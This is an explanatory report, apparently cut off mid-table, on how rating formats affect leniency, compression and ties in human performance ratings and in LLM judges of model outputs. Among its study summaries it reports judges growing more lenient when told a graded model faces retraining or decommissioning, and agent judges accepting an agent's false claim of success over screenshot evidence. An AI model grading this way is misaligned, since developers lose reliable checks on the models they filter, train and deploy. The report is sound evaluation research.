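# Rating formats that counter leniency in human preference labels and AI grading

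## Rating formats, and the three ways a lenient score goes wrong

A rating format is the form a grader's judgment must take: a score on a scale, a choice between two items, an order of several items, or a grade that only a fixed share of items may receive. Psychologists have studied these formats for about a century, at first mostly in ratings of soldiers and employees. They noticed early that many raters score work higher than it deserves, a tendency called leniency. The opposite is severity. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the word "lenient" to the psychologist Kneeland, who used it in 1929 for raters whose marks were well above the middle of the scale.

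The same problem now affects artificial intelligence, where people and programs grade the answers that language models write. Often the grader is itself a large language model (LLM). An LLM judge receives grading instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a score or a verdict.

Developers use such grades in three ways. They may accept or reject single answers, for instance to keep only good ones in a training set. They may have a model write several answers to one question and show the user the best, which is called best-of-N selection. Or they may train a model on the grades. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences among its answers and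 use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

### Four formats

An absolute score is a number or label for one item on a fixed scale. In Lambert's example, the scale runs from 1, for an answer that is incorrect or unhelpful, to 5, for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. The grader needs to see only that answer.

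In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with "tie" as a third option. Some forms also record how much better it is, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". This is again a number from 1 to 5, but it compares the two answers without grading either one. Analysts can turn many such choices into a score for each item, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every item a hidden strength.

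A ranking puts several items in order. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

A quota, or forced distribution, fixes what share of items may or must receive each grade. The usual example comes from the workplace. Brown's textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 1* describes companies that make managers sort staff into five to seven categories along a bell curve. For model answers, a quota might allow at most two in every ten to receive the top grade.

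### A model of a lenient rater

A small formula is enough to show what can go wrong with an absolute score:

score = round(a + b × quality + noise)

The result also has to stay on the scale, so anything above 10 on a 1-to-10 scale becomes 10. The offset *a* raises or lowers every score by the same amount. The slope *b* is how much the score rises when quality rises by one point. The noise varies from item to item. A perfect rater has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and no noise. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) uses much the same straight line in its simulations, with a slope and an offset for each reviewer, but swaps the letters.

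Take four answers of quality 9, 7, 6 and 3, and a rater with *a* = 5.5, *b* = 0.4 and no noise.

| Answer | Quality | Before rounding | Score | Should pass at 7 | Does pass at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9.1 | 9 | yes | yes |
| B | 7 | 8.3 | 8 | yes | yes |
| C | 6 | 7.9 | 8 | no | yes |
| D | 3 | 6.7 | 7 | no | yes |

The mean score is 8, which is 1.75 above the mean true quality of 6.25. This gap is the inflation, the average signed difference between the scores and a reference score, here the true quality. The scores also span only two points, while the qualities span six. This is compression, the use of only a narrow part of the scale, so that unequal items get equal or nearly equal scores. B and C tie, so the tie rate is one pair in six. With a pass mark of 7, all four answers pass instead of two.

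Apart from the tie, the ordering of the items (whether better ones score above worse ones) is still correct, but their placement (where the scores sit on the scale) is badly off. Only noise can reverse the order. Suppose the rater is 0.7 too harsh on A and 0.4 too generous on B. The scores become 8.4 and 8.7, which round to 8 and 9, so the worse answer wins. A rater with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 who made the same two errors would give 8.3 and 7.4, and still put A first. Noise is therefore more likely to reverse the order when compression has already pushed the scores together.

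So the three faults are not independent. Before rounding, and as long as no score hits the end of the scale, inflation equals *a* − (1 − *b*) × mean quality, so it depends on the slope as well as the offset. In the example, the weakest answer gains four points and the best gains none. A high offset can also cause compression on its own, because the scale has a ceiling. With *a* = 4 and a perfect slope of 1, the four answers score 10, 10, 10 and 7. Real judges do score near the ceiling. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that two judges from the Qwen family, scoring solutions to research-level mathematics out of 10, put most of their scores close to 10. In *You're Hired* (2026), an LLM interviewer gave all ten of its candidates 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers plainly differed in quality.

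A slope of 0.4 is within the range that has been measured. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared five automated judges with trained human raters on essays by learners of English and found slopes between 0.29 and 0.44. These judges scored lower than the humans, so compression can occur without leniency. Slopes of this kind also come out too low when the human scores are noisy. Some essays land in the bottom group partly because their human score happened to be too low, which makes any second score look generous. To guard against this, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, sorted four sets of essays by one human rater's scores and measured the judges against another's. Compression was clear in two sets, absent in a third and reversed in the fourth. It is therefore common, but not common enough to assume without checking.

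Measuring inflation also requires a reference point. Most of the articles that Saal and colleagues reviewed measured leniency by comparing the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. This assumes that average work deserves a middle rating, but, as they point out, employers try hard to get better work than that by hiring and training well. A team whose members all earn 8 out of 10 may be good. Checking this requires a reference from outside the ratings, such as the average of several experts' scores, and the experts will disagree among themselves.

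### Central tendency and halo

Two other rating errors look like leniency but are distinct from it. One is central tendency, which means avoiding both ends of the scale. In the formula, it is the same low slope with a different offset. If *b* stays at 0.4 and *a* falls to 3.2, the four answers score 7, 6, 6 and 4. The best loses two points, the worst gains one, and an answer that should pass now falls below the pass mark of 7. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, observed this pattern when they asked three families of models to score patients' clock drawings from 0 to 5, a screening test for cognitive impairment. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to those that deserved a 5. The average can look acceptable despite such errors, which affect the patients for whom the test matters most.

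Halo occurs when a grader gives one item several sub-scores, say for accuracy, clarity and tone, and lets one general impression affect them all. A grader who likes an answer's tone also marks up its accuracy, and one who dislikes the tone marks accuracy down, so halo need not raise the average score. In the formula, halo is an error shared by all of an item's sub-scores. Sub-scores that rise and fall together don't prove this error, because some people really are good at everything. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, the next chapter of the same textbook, calls this "true halo".

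The textbook advises having supervisors rate different traits at separate times. Sunkavalli tested the equivalent for LLM judges by requesting each sub-score in a separate call. On a measure of halo that tries to remove real differences in ability, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with drops for five of six judges. The study's two comparisons with trained people gave opposite results, so it is still unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than they do.

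### What each use needs

A fixed threshold works only if it is set at the right score. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from their titles and abstracts. The scale ran from 1 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The model's scores averaged 2.13 points higher than the human reviewers', and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8. It rejected only 4.3% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below the threshold. Its decisions matched theirs 42.2% of the time, while rejecting every paper would have matched 60.3%.

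The absolute scores went wrong mainly in where they placed papers on the scale, not in how they ordered them. Huang and Zhou also ran a tournament of pairwise comparisons, scored with the Elo system from chess. It ordered the papers about as well as the absolute scores did (rank correlations with the reviewers of 0.41 and 0.42), yet it caught 66.4% of the papers below the threshold. They then took all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's cut-off until it rejected the true share of papers. With that change, the absolute scores agreed with the reviewers slightly better than the tournament did. The tournament had therefore improved only the placement, partly because Huang and Zhou stretched its results to fill the scale from 1 to 10. Both methods agreed poorly with the reviewers after the change, so neither is accurate enough to decide on papers alone.

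Severity does the same harm in the other direction. Sunkavalli had twelve LLM judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on a 1,000-point scale. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of the 977 essays. Correlation does not detect this kind of error, because shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

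Choosing the best of several answers requires scores that put them in the right order and, above all, give the best one a clear lead. If one rater scores them all, a shared offset is harmless as long as it does not push scores into the ceiling. The rater in the table still picks A. If the slope falls to 0.1, with *a* = 8, the scores become 9, 9, 9 and 8. A, B and C now tie, and picking one of them at random gives an average quality of 7.3, compared with 9 for A.

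Ties are common in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about twenty different values, and roughly two thirds of the pairs tied, compared with 16% in the reference scores. Picking the answer it scored highest captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick. The overall correlation with the reference scores looked decent at 0.47, but much of it reflected differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. A coarser scale can make ties even more common. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) found that with a yes-or-no verdict, the top score was tied in 77–78% of prompts.

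The offset becomes a problem when different raters score different items. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) gives the example of a lenient reviewer who scores only between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who scores only between 0 and 0.4. Even if each reviewer orders their assigned papers perfectly, a combined list would rank the lenient reviewer's worst paper above the strict reviewer's best.

The standard method of training a reward model on preferences uses only the differences between scores, as Lambert explains, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Group-normalised rewards, which compare each answer with others to the same prompt, also remove a shared offset. Ties do matter, because developers often build preference pairs from absolute scores by matching a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, and two equal scores yield no pair. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM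 Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring answers from 1 to 5, put the preferred answer strictly above the rejected one only 50.1% of the time. A smaller model, InternLM2.5, did so 16.9% of the time.

Correcting the scores afterward can't undo all of this damage. Subtracting 1.75 from every score in the table would repair the average, but it could not separate B from C, because rounding has already erased the 0.4 points between them. A format can act earlier, while people are still rating. *Two is better than one* (2026), a study of rating scales for online platforms, contrasts designs that change people's calibration at this stage with corrections made afterward. Changes at this stage don't always improve the ordering, though. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* gave two judges differently worded instructions, and the scores moved along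 the scale, but the rankings of the solutions still correlated above 0.9.

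## How lenient human raters and model graders are, and why

### When a rating affects someone's pay

Managers give some ratings to decide pay, promotion or dismissal, and others only for research or to help staff improve. In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that the first kind, called administrative ratings, would be higher. Later studies split about evenly on whether they were right. In *Where all the Children are Above Average*, Jawahar and Williams (1998) pooled 22 studies (total sample 57,775) that varied the purpose of the ratings and compared the averages.

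Administrative ratings were 0.25 standard deviations higher than research ratings, or 0.32 after correcting for random error, which makes such a gap look smaller than it is. If ratings follow a bell curve and a fixed threshold would give 16% of staff a bonus on research ratings, the uncorrected gap alone would raise that share to about 23%. Research ratings may also be too high, but comparing the two sets measures only the leniency that the administrative purpose adds.

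Jawahar and Williams counted every study equally because three studies supplied 92% of the total sample (weighting by size raises the uncorrected average to 0.40). They estimated that the true effect varies widely between settings, from −0.46 to 1.11, so in some settings raters probably give lower scores when pay depends on them. Managers do sometimes mark down a rebellious subordinate who performs well.

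The effect was largest where the ratings had real consequences. It was 0.41 in the field and 0.09 in the laboratory, 0.50 for raters from real organisations and 0.22 for students, and 0.40 for people rating their subordinates and 0.09 for people rating their superiors. These differences are significant only on one-sided tests, and the laboratory figure comes from six studies, but all three differences are in the same direction.

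The meta-analysis also compared three rating formats. A graphic scale, the ordinary kind, is a line or row of grades from poor to excellent. A behaviourally anchored scale describes what an employee at each grade does. On a forced-choice form, the rater picks between statements that look equally flattering but differ in how well they predict performance, so a rater who wants to inflate doesn't know which to pick. The purpose effect was 0.34 on graphic scales, 0.18 on forced-choice forms and 0.03 on behaviourally anchored scales. The smaller effect on forced-choice forms is roughly what their designers hoped for, since they introduced the format to defeat deliberate inflation. But none of the differences is significant, and the forced-choice figure comes from three studies and the behaviourally anchored figure from two, so the results justify testing these formats but don't show that they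 work.

### Rising scores on a labour platform

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) tracked about ten years of ratings on an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry, and rate them from one to five stars when the contract ends. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Within six years, the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Scores also rose in all four other marketplaces for which they obtained data.

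Better work could explain such a rise. Good freelancers may have joined, bad ones may have left, and the platform's search tools may have improved. To separate this from falling standards, Filippas and colleagues used the same employers' written comments as a second measure of satisfaction, one under less pressure to rise. They trained a program on early comments to predict star ratings from the words, then applied it to later comments. Between early 2006 and early 2016, the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the program predicted an average of only 4.25 for the 2016 comments. The difference of 0.61 stars, about two thirds of the rise, is their estimate of inflation.

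Other versions of the calculation attribute somewhat less of the rise to inflation. In the 2019 version of the study, Filippas and colleagues trained the program on a larger and later sample, which put inflation's share at 56.6%. They also compared identical sentences from 2008 and 2015 and found that the same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half of the total rise between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

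All these estimates assume that employers kept using words in the same way. There are signs that written praise inflated too, such as one employer calling a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If it did, the true share is higher.

The platform's private ratings are more direct evidence. Starting in 2013, it asked employers whether they would hire a freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. Almost nobody combined private praise with a bad public score. The platform later changed the private question to a scale from 0 to 10. Over nine months, these private scores fell while the public scores for the same contracts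 rose.

Many of these employers therefore knew the work was bad and chose not to say so. A format that only helped them judge more accurately would not have changed their public scores much.

### Model graders that score high

Many model graders are lenient too, even though they never have to face the person they grade. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave an early estimate of this leniency for models that marked answers as correct or incorrect. It assumed that a judge reaches the right verdict with some probability and otherwise calls the answer "correct" with a second probability, the leniency bias. A judge that guessed evenly in those other cases would have a bias of 0.5. Mistral-7B had a bias of 0.87 and Llama 2 70B had 0.99, meaning that Llama marked nearly every answer correct in those cases. JudgeLM-7B, which was trained specifically for judging, had a bias of 0.19, so it tended to mark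 answers incorrect instead.

Scores on a longer scale show the same tendency, and they also bunch in a narrow range. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, twelve judge models scored two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one that a preference dataset had marked as better ("chosen") and one it had marked as worse ("rejected"). The judges saw one answer at a time and scored it ten times on a 5-point scale and ten times on a 10-point scale. On the 10-point scale, chosen answers often averaged above 8. Two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

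This does not quite prove leniency, because a rejected answer is only the worse of two and may still be good, and the study had no trusted scores to check against. The evidence for score compression is clearer, since the judges often failed to tell apart answers that GPT-4, the reference, could.

The study measured judges' agreement with GPT-4's preferences in two ways. Strict agreement requires a higher score for the preferred answer, while tie-tolerant agreement also accepts equal scores. The tie rate is the tie-tolerant figure minus the strict one, and the remaining pairs are those the judge scored in the reverse order from GPT-4. The table gives the resulting shares for three judges and the average of all twelve.

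| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Average of twelve | 1–5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% |
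| Average of twelve | 1–10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% |

On a five-point scale, the average judge gave tied scores to more than half of the pairs. A ten-point scale cut the tie rate by 17.6 percentage points, but 9.4 of those became correct orderings and 8.2 became wrong ones, which is little better than chance. Llama 3 70B correctly ordered most of the pairs it no longer tied, so its five-point scores had left out some real information. InternLM2.5 got about as many wrong as right.

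The judges were inconsistent, which is part of the problem. When they scored the same answer ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50%. Because the scores were so close together, this noise easily changes which of two answers scores higher.

Leniency is easier to establish when a task has a definite outcome. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a computer-use agent, a program that operates a computer by clicking and typing, finished its task. Mistaken acceptances outnumbered mistaken rejections by three to one across all judges and by about two to one among the strongest. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was strict and caught more of the failures but also rejected more of the successes.

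### Model graders that score low, or near the middle

Other studies found model graders harsher than people. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) had 23 models answer 43 essay questions from mock final exams for Chartered Financial Analysts. A certified human grader and GPT-4.1 each marked all 989 answers. They gave identical marks to about 70% of the answers, but the human's average was 68.4 out of 100 and GPT-4.1's was 62.8.

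The human grader gave 20 of the 23 models higher marks than GPT-4.1 did. The largest gap, 14.1 points, was for GPT-4.1's own essays, so it did not favour them. If the study's 65% pass mark for the whole exam applied to the essays alone, 15 models would pass with the human's marks and 10 with GPT-4.1's. With only one human grader, the data can't show whether GPT-4.1 was harsh or the human was generous.

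Rao and Callison-Burch had more human raters to compare with. Besides the learner essays already described, they tested judges on six other sets of material with graded criteria, including dialogues and replies from AI assistants. On six of the seven sets, three LLM judges and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning, all gave lower scores on average than the human raters. On the essays, 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. The pattern held with more reasoning effort and with more expensive models from the same companies. But a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, gave higher scores than the humans on three sets and lower scores on three others. Its result on the essays depends on how the human labels are rounded, since almost half of them fell exactly between two levels.

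The LLM judges scored the assistant replies too low, and these replies are the closest match to the answers in the twelve-judge study. LLM judges are therefore not lenient in general. Sunkavalli's audit supports the same conclusion, since some judges scored the same essays far more harshly than others.

In the clock-drawing study, GPT-5 scored some drawings too high and others too low. Zhang and colleagues used 597 drawings, with about a hundred at each level from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to nearly 60% of the drawings that deserved a 0. It gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings that deserved one, but also to 26 drawings that deserved a 4.

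The straight-line model of a rater can reconcile some of these results. In the earlier example of central tendency, with an offset of 3.2 and a slope of 0.4, scores average 0.8 points too high on a batch with an average quality of 4 and a full point too low on a batch with an average quality of 7. The same judge can therefore look lenient in one study and severe in another because the work it graded differed in quality. This can't be the whole explanation, because different judges also disagree about the same items.

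### The cost of giving a bad grade

The best-supported cause of human leniency is that a bad grade has consequences the rater wants to avoid. Jawahar and Williams suggest that a manager may want to avoid an unpleasant conversation, protect a subordinate's raise or encourage a poor performer. Their meta-analysis didn't measure these motives, but it found larger leniency effects where the motives should be strongest. They also expected even more leniency when managers decided directly on a raise instead of giving a rating, but the effects were practically equal (0.32 and 0.34). Only three studies covered direct decisions.

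Filippas and colleagues express the idea in a small model with two grades, good and bad. After a bad job, an employer reports honestly if

b > c × Δw

Here *b* is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δw is the pay the worker loses through a bad grade, and *c* is the share of that loss that the employer bears through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. Δw depends on what other employers do. Suppose half of the workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. A bad grade then costs the worker 0.36 of the value of a successful job if every employer is honest, but 0.18 if none is, because employers can no longer learn much about a worker from a good grade.

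In this basic version, a bad grade hurts a worker less as more employers inflate, which explains why inflation slows and levels off. This fits less well with the same paper's claim that a two-star rating hurts the worker more each year as other ratings rise. A model with more than two grades might support that claim, since a four-star rating can go from a good sign to a bad one when everyone else has five.

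In March 2015 the platform began to publish averages of the private scores. It updated each freelancer's average only after five new scores, so that nobody could tell who had given which. Private scores started to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. In the preferred estimate of the 2019 version, the gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by 0.07 points on the 10-point scale immediately, and by a further 0.011 points each month. At that rate, the average would reach the maximum in about seven years.

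Freelancers could rarely identify a harsh employer under this system, so fear of retaliation is an unlikely reason for the rise. Reluctance to damage someone's prospects is a more likely one. Fear may still matter for public ratings, where 20% of employers in a platform survey said they had felt pressure to be more positive. The evidence is limited because the rule changed for everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. Filippas and colleagues refer only to "likely causes" in the abstract of the version published in 2022. Still, the result matters for the design of rating forms because anonymity did not prevent inflation once the scores had consequences.

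Telling a language model the consequences of its verdicts can affect how it grades, even though it has no pay or working relationships to protect. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three judges what would happen to the model they were grading as a result of their verdicts: retraining, decommissioning or deployment. In 58 of 72 combinations of judge and test condition, the judges became more lenient or did not change. They also leaned towards leniency when told about deployment, although they had been expected to be stricter before a release out of concern for safety.

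The study offers two explanations, a general avoidance of conflict and a habit that models learned in training, but its results don't distinguish between them. The finding also doesn't explain leniency in ordinary grading, where the instructions usually mention no consequences. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, removing all medical wording from the instructions in case the idea of a diagnosis was making GPT-5 cautious. GPT-5 did worse, giving the top score to only 5% of the drawings that deserved it.

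### Other proposed causes

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* suggests that judges are generous because most answers look good on their own. This is plausible for people too, since readers may not notice what a fluent answer omits until they see a more complete one. But the study didn't test this explanation, which would require the same judges to score the same answers alone and side by side.

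The other results give it mixed support. GPT-4.1 marked the CFA essays with a model answer in view and was harsh, as the idea predicts. But the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch saw no example answers and were also harsh. So having nothing to compare with is not enough to make a judge lenient, although it may contribute. It probably isn't the main problem for managers, who usually know their whole team.

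Training may also make model graders lenient. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours answers that people like, and people tend to like agreeable ones. *Context Over Content* names this as a possible source of leniency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same kind of training passes on a human reluctance to use the ends of the scale. Training would then have to explain both high scores and middling ones, and be consistent with strict judges such as GPT-5.2. This explanation applies only to models, and it remains a conjecture because neither study ran the proper test of comparing a model's scores before and after this training.

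Sometimes the judge relies on the wrong evidence. In *OSReward*, the verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots, so judges often missed failed runs that ended with a claim of success. This explanation has better support than the last two, at least for judges of agents, because its effect can be measured in the verdicts. It also implies a different remedy, since a judge that accepts a false report will misplace that item on any scale and may well prefer it in a comparison.

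Finally, a grader may be strict because its instructions call for it. The prompt for the CFA essays told GPT-4.1 to be strict and to apply the grading details exactly, and the model answers were shorter than most of the essays. Shetty and colleagues suspect that the prompt and the short model answers both lowered the marks, but they did not vary either one.

Missing instructions may have a similar effect. Human raters often learn conventions that the written criteria leave out, such as how many small grammar mistakes a top essay may contain. A model that sees only the criteria may take them literally and withhold the top level. Rao and Callison-Burch list this as a possible reason for their judges' low scores, along with shared habits from training and a general reluctance to award top levels. They say they can't separate these explanations with their data, and propose repeating the essay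 test with sample essays for each level. In the clock-drawing study, 30 scored examples raised the share of deserved top scores that GPT-5 gave from 22% to 52%, but raised the share of deserved zeros only from 35% to 41%.

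## Absolute scales: wording, anchors and number of points

A designer who wants to keep absolute scores can still change the words that label the scale, the examples attached to its points, and the number of points. Psychologists tested such changes on human raters for decades, and researchers are now repeating some of this work on LLM judges.

### Three scales for the same trait

Graphic scales, the ordinary rows of grades, are the oldest absolute scales. *Performance Appraisal Part 1* gives a typical item, "Communication skills", with five answers: poor, fair, good, very good and excellent. The form doesn't explain what good communication is, or whether it means the same for a salesperson as for a software developer, so two managers can agree on everything they saw an employee do and still circle different answers. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a committee's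 review of appraisal research, reports that decades of studies found graphic ratings lenient, unreliable and bunched in a narrow range. Many researchers blamed the lack of guidance.

Smith and Kendall proposed the behaviourally anchored scale in 1963 to supply that guidance. An item on communication might look like this:

| Score | Communication with colleagues |
|---|---|
| 5 | Warns everyone affected by a delay before they notice it, and explains what happens next |
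| 3 | Reports delays at the weekly meeting and answers questions when asked |
| 1 | Lets colleagues find out about a delay from the customer |

The rater looks for the description closest to the employee's usual behaviour. Good descriptions take a lot of work to write. Designers first ask people who know the job for critical incidents, meaning examples of especially good or bad work, and then have two or three groups of employees review the results. An early project on military officers collected and analysed more than 3,000 incidents.

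Blanz and Ghiselli's mixed standard scale, from 1972, keeps the descriptions but hides the scale from the rater. The form lists the three statements above in random order, without numbers, among statements about other traits. For each statement, the rater marks whether the employee is better than, equal to or worse than the description, and someone else works out the score. An employee can match one of the three statements, fall between two of them, or lie beyond either end, so the answers distinguish seven levels. Contradictory answers also reveal careless raters, such as one who marks an employee as better than the best description but worse than the middle one.

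Raters find it harder to aim for a high score when they don't see the numbers. But they can still tell which of these statements are flattering, so a manager who wants to protect a subordinate can mark "better" for every statement.

### A halt to format research

Some early comparisons favoured the behavioural anchors. In a 1973 study that the National Research Council describes, Campbell and colleagues had senior staff in a department store company rate 537 managers on two forms. One was a behaviourally anchored scale. On the other, which listed single behaviours, the raters marked how often the manager showed each one. The anchored scale produced less leniency and less halo.

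Both forms, however, used the same definitions of good performance, taken from the same job analysis, so the study compared two ways of presenting the same content. Several other comparisons had this flaw, so they could have missed a real advantage of anchored scales over vague ones.

Later reviews mostly agreed that the type of scale has very little effect on the quality of ratings, as long as the form clearly defines both the traits and the points on the scale. The number of points also matters little. In an influential 1980 review, Landy and Farr found no gain in reliability beyond five points, and a loss with fewer than three or more than nine.

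Landy and Farr reviewed hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years and concluded that work on formats had brought little improvement. They called for a moratorium on it and wanted psychologists to study how raters notice, remember and judge performance instead. Some of that later work helps explain why the forms had helped so little. Supervisors seem to remember general impressions, such as "hard-working" or "mature", more than particular acts. When a form asks about behaviour, they may reconstruct it from the impression, in which case carefully written anchors add little.

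Three decades later, Landy still held that rating performance is much more complicated than it appears. According to the psychologist Gorman, Landy lifted the moratorium in 2009.

Gorman objects that the old studies used the wrong measure. They mostly judged a format by whether it reduced leniency, central tendency or halo, and these "errors" are only weakly related to accuracy. If a new form leads the manager of an excellent team to take a point off everyone, measured leniency falls but the ratings become less accurate. Saal and colleagues also found that researchers defined and measured these errors inconsistently across more than 20 articles. The old literature is weak evidence that formats don't affect accuracy, because much of it never measured accuracy.

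Some later studies found that certain formats produced more accurate ratings than others. One tested the frame-of-reference scale, which Gorman helped develop. The scale defines a trait and describes effective and ineffective behaviour before asking for ratings from 1 to 5. Under "Problem solving", for example, raters read that poor problem solvers decide too early or confuse the details, then rate how far a colleague "considers multiple solutions to problems". In a laboratory study of 151 students, this scale produced more accurate ratings than a control form and did about as well as a training course for raters. Gorman also cites a 2001 study in which a computer-adaptive scale was more accurate than graphic and behaviourally anchored scales. The computer-adaptive scale selects its questions based on the rater's earlier answers.

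So clearer scales can probably improve ordering, at least among raters who are trying to be accurate. It is less clear whether they restrain raters who have reasons to be generous. Gorman lists using frame-of-reference scales for administrative decisions as a subject for future research, and the small purpose effect that Jawahar and Williams found on behaviourally anchored scales came from only two studies.

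### Word labels on a labour platform

A randomised trial in an online labour market provides better evidence on this point. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari report that the platform added a question to clients' feedback form on freelancers. Clients saw one of six versions. One asked for a number. The other five offered verbal answers: one asked about the client's expectations, one used adjectives, and three asked for a comparison with the average. One of these three also told clients that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score, and another put the answers in random order.

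On the numeric version, 80.6% of freelancers got the top rating, compared with at most 35.8% on the verbal versions. According to Stanford Engineering's account of the trial, at least half of freelancers on the verbal versions got the equivalent of two, three or four stars. The numeric version was also an extra question, so clients weren't simply being more candid because they had already given a public rating elsewhere on the form. The drop also occurred when clients weren't promised that their answer would have no effect.

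The verbal scales were skewed to the positive end, with several labels for different degrees of good work. For example, such a scale might use the labels "poor", "acceptable", "good", "very good", "outstanding" and "best I have ever hired". On many platforms, clients give the top number for any acceptable job and use the lower numbers to show how disappointed they were. On the verbal scale, a satisfied client can choose "good", which is both true and kind, and still have three higher labels for better work.

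This makes it personally easier for customers to answer honestly. Garg gave Stanford Engineering a second reason for the drop, which is that customers don't know what four or five stars are supposed to mean. The verbal labels address both problems, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

In the straight-line model of a rater, the labels raise the ceiling. The earlier rater with an offset of 4 and a slope of 1 gave the four answers 10, 10, 10 and 7 because the scale stopped at 10. With a higher ceiling, the same rater would have given 13, 11, 10 and 7, so the three best answers would no longer tie, even though the offset is the same.

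Garg and Johari checked whether the ratings predicted clients' later behaviour, because lower scores alone don't prove that the new scale is more informative. Clients who gave a freelancer the top verbal label were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire that person during the trial than clients who gave the top number.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 100 clients use each scale, and that 42 in each group later rehire.

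| Scale | Rating | Clients | Rehires | Rehire rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Top | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Numeric | Lower | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Verbal | Top | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Verbal | Lower | 60 | 16 | 27% |

The verbal scale has a higher rehire rate in both rows, although the totals are equal. This is Simpson's paradox, which also appeared in the trial's data. It arises because many satisfied clients moved from the top row to the lower one. The useful comparison is between the two top rows. If the verbal labels had divided the satisfied clients at random, the top group would still have rehired at about 50%. The higher rate means the labels separated the very satisfied from the merely satisfied, so they improved the ordering as well as the placement.

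Rehiring reflects the opinion of the same client who gave the rating, and that opinion may not help the next client. Garg and Johari therefore also estimated each freelancer's quality from the trial data and used a model to compare how much each scale revealed about it. The positively skewed scales again revealed much more than the others.

It is encouraging that the verbal ratings did not inflate during the trial, but star ratings took years to inflate on the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, and the platform's private scores rose only once they had consequences. Raters have no established norm for a new question, and freelancers haven't yet learned to ask for its top label. A short trial can't show whether "good" would remain an acceptable grade after several years of affecting people's income.

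### Numbers, labels and examples for LLM judges

Language models have habits with numbers too, and some of these have little to do with the work being graded. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small models from the Llama and Qwen families score 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence. The scale always had five points, but the numbers ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. A judge that treated these as the same scale would agree with human raters equally well each time. The rank correlations with the human scores were:

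| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

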